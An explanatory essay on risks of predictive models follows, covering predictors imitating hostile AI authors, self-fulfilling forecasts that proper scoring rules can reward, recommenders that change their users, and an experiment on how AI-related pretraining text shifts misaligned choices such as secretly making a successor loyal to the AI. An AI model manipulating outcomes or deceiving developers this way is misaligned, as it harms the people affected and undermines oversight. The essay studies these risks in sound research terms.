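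Suppose a model has two possible explanations for a document that claims to solve a hard research problem within a year. It assigns a 1 in 10,000 chance that human researchers would produce such a document, and a 1 in 1,000 chance that a hostile AI would publish one to manipulate its readers. Once the model is prompted with the information that the document exists, the AI is ten times as likely as the researchers to be the author, which gives it a probability of about 91%. An accurate predictor would then mostly write what it expects that AI to write. The result could be dangerous even if the predictor were no more capable than a human, although a less capable model would imitate such an AI imperfectly.

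Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues consider prompts that describe worlds in which advanced AI is unlikely, such as one where a disaster has destroyed chip factories. This has limited benefit, because the model may believe that a hostile AI already exists and could fake the description. They also suggest asking only for work that humans could plausibly do.

The evidence that a language model might imitate a hostile superintelligence is weak. GPT-3.5 wrote an article about AI and, when asked to complete a sentence about the article's author, named "an AI writer". But it had received further training, which could have biased it towards this answer, and recognising an AI's style is very different from imitating a hostile superintelligence. The argument also depends on the model reasoning carefully about where a document came from instead of imitating typical documents of that kind.

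### Forecasts that make themselves true

A predictor can also affect the events it predicts. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (2009) reports that the sociologist Robert Merton coined the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" in 1948 and illustrated it with a run on a bank. If enough people expect a bank to fail, they withdraw their money, and the bank fails.

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, turn this into an example with numbers. A newspaper's AI publishes a probability p that a bank will suffer a run, and readers respond to the forecast. The actual probability of a run is then

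f(p) = p − 1.5 × (p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

The last part is zero when p is 0.1, 0.6 or 0.9, so a forecast of 10%, 60% or 90% comes true if the newspaper publishes it. Such a forecast is called a fixed point.

The quadratic score is twice the probability that the forecast gave to what happened, minus the sum of the squares of all the forecast's probabilities. It is a proper scoring rule, meaning that honest forecasts get the best expected score as long as they can't influence the outcome. A 10% forecast of a run scores 0.98 if there is no run and −0.62 if there is one, which averages 0.82 when the chance of a run is 10%. The table gives expected scores for several forecasts.

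| Published chance of a run | Actual chance after publication | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 8.2% | 0.84 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.82 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.52 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.82 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.89 |

The 10% and 90% forecasts are equally accurate and get the same score, so accuracy alone gives no reason to choose the one that will probably save the bank. They also tie under the usual loss for language models, with an average surprise of 0.47 bits each.

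A forecaster that simply maximised its quadratic score would forecast a 100% chance of a run rather than choose either of these, because that forecast gets the highest score. It is 5.4 percentage points too high, but it makes the outcome easier to predict, which raises the score by more than the error lowers it.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild conditions, the forecast with the highest expected score is almost never a fixed point, unless it rules out some outcome entirely. Chan (2022) had already shown in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* that proper scoring rules can reward a forecaster for manipulating the world, and proposed a simple class of rules to prevent this in his two-outcome model.

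For two outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues can also design rules that bring the best forecast as close to honesty as they like, if there is a limit on how strongly forecasts affect events. But these rules penalize errors at some probabilities vastly more than errors at others, which would make them impractical. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can guarantee arbitrarily small errors.

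### When training rewards influence

The scores in the table would encourage manipulation only if training accounted for the effect of each forecast. A learning procedure does this if it chooses the forecast p to maximise the expected score S(p, f(p)), because f(p), the chance of a run, depends on p.

Another procedure publishes a forecast, records how often runs follow, and treats that frequency as fixed while it improves the forecast. Under a proper scoring rule, the best next forecast is the recorded frequency. The first forecast determines which fixed point the procedure approaches. If it is 50%, the forecasts fall to 47.6%, then 44.6%, and continue towards 10%. If it is 70%, they rise to 71.8%, then 73.8%, and approach 90%. The forecasts still influence what happens to the bank, but no step rewards the procedure for that influence.

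Ordinary pretraining gives a model even less reason to influence events, because the text it predicts already exists. But comparing models after release can still favor influence. Suppose that, across many similar banks, one model tends to announce a 10% chance of a run and another announces 100%. The second would have the better average score, so a developer who kept the model with the best record would select the one that causes bank runs, even if neither model's training had rewarded influence.

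Learning to learn can create the same incentive. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies systems that change the data they later receive. For example, a program that recommends articles can change its readers' interests or drive some readers away. An inner loop may treat the readers as fixed, but an outer loop that scores the program on its later performance can reward it for ending up with readers who are easier to predict.

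Krueger and colleagues tested this in a simple simulation of content recommendation, where strong meta-learners improved their performance by changing their users. The researchers also built small tests for such behaviour. Meta-learning and Q-learning sometimes failed these tests, but both passed with a countermeasure the researchers proposed. Because these were toy environments, the results show that the incentive can influence what a system learns to do, but not how strong it is in commercial systems.

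In an extreme case, a model might conclude that it is predicting its own output, so that whatever it wrote would be correct. *Conditioning Predictive Models* describes this as a problem because it becomes hard to guarantee anything about what the model will do. In the notation of the bank example, f(p) would equal p for every forecast. The quadratic score would then be highest at 0% and 100%, so a procedure that maximised it would favour those two forecasts.

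### Descriptions of AI in training text

Training text can affect a model's behaviour even when no part of training rewards influence. Much of what people write about AI describes systems that deceive their makers or seek power, and a model that learns to predict this text may expect an AI assistant to behave in the same way. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested this by training four language models with 6.9 billion parameters each. The models had the same design and differed in what their training text contained about AI:

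- The first used ordinary text, with 500 billion tokens of web text followed by 50 billion tokens of longer and higher-quality material.
- The second used similar text after a filter had removed most discussion of AI. The filter flagged 9.3% of the main training data.
- The third used the ordinary text plus artificial documents in which AI systems behave badly, which made up about 1% of the total.
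- The fourth used the ordinary text plus a similar amount of artificial documents in which AI systems face the same kinds of situation and behave well.

The artificial documents included news articles, research papers and science fiction. To measure their effect, Tice and colleagues told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it 4,174 questions, each with two possible actions. In one, the assistant is designing its successor and can either make it follow the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the assistant's own values. The researchers count the second choice as misaligned, meaning contrary to what the developers intend.

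Another language model wrote the questions using texts about AI safety. For each question based on articles and similar sources, there were thousands of artificial documents about similar scenarios. There were none for the questions based on textbooks, so those questions test whether the effect carries over to other situations. The table gives the share of misaligned choices before any further training.

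| Training text | Questions from articles | Questions from textbooks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

The documents about well-behaved AI had by far the largest effect, and that effect carried over to the textbook questions. The documents about badly behaved AI had a small effect on the article questions and none on the others. Choosing at random would give 50%, so the score of 51% could come from a model with no clear tendency and isn't good evidence that the model reliably misbehaves.

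The researchers then gave all four models the same further training on conversations and on pairs of better and worse answers. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on ordinary text still made the misaligned choice 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model whose earlier training included text about well-behaved AI. But the model whose earlier training included text about badly behaved AI now did better than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for later training to correct.

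The timing of the documents also mattered. In a separate comparison after the further training, the model that had seen documents about well-behaved AI throughout its original training made misaligned choices 13.2% of the time. A model that saw them only in the last 1% of its original training did so 15.2% of the time, although it had read about a tenth as many. Average scores on seven ordinary tests of ability fell by two to four percentage points in the models that had read about well-behaved AI.

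The experiment was well controlled in that the researchers changed the training text themselves instead of comparing existing models. But they trained each version only once, so chance differences between runs could account for some of the smaller effects. The models were also small by current standards, and their further training did not include the reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks that leading developers use. Choosing between two written options is also much easier than acting over a long task, and a model might choose the right option but not act that way when it has real tools.

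The results fit the simulator view, since each model's answers moved towards the behaviour of the AI characters in its training text. They do not show that any model had a learned objective. To establish that, researchers would need to find a goal that the network represents and show that changing it changes the model's plans, including in unfamiliar situations. Tice and colleagues describe the formation of goals in language models as understudied. They released their models so that others can compare the internal workings of networks that differ only in their training text about AI.

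### Setting goals that the loss does not specify

Training text is one of the few ways developers can encourage good behaviour in a predictor before giving it any rewards. Tice and colleagues' results favour adding examples of good behaviour over only removing discussion of bad behaviour. Their filtered model had seen little about how an AI should act in a difficult situation, whereas the added documents often described an AI considering a harmful action and explained why it chose another. Developers can add such documents late in a model's training, without retraining it from scratch.

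Later training must then cover the same kinds of behaviour. After further training, the model trained on text about well-behaved AI made slightly more misaligned choices than before. Tice and colleagues think this is because the safety examples dealt mainly with toxic or dangerous requests from users, not with deception or power-seeking by the model.

If a system's forecasts can affect events, developers also need to control how they score it. They can test it on past events or on forecasts that nobody will see, and treat outcomes as fixed when they update its parameters. They need the same care when choosing between finished models, because picking the one with the best record on public forecasts can reward the influence that training avoided rewarding.

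For systems that act, more varied training can rule out some wrong objectives. Adding a few blue doors and red vases to the training mazes would stop an agent from earning full reward by going to anything red. But designers can only separate the objectives they think of, and a new maze may differ in ways that none of the training mazes did.

Even perfect inner alignment would not give a curious agent a useful task. A robot whose learned objective exactly matched its novelty reward would look for new experiences whether or not anyone benefited. Someone would still have to tell it what to do with what it had learned, through a task reward, an instruction or a separate controller, and would again face the problem of matching the system's objective to what people want.
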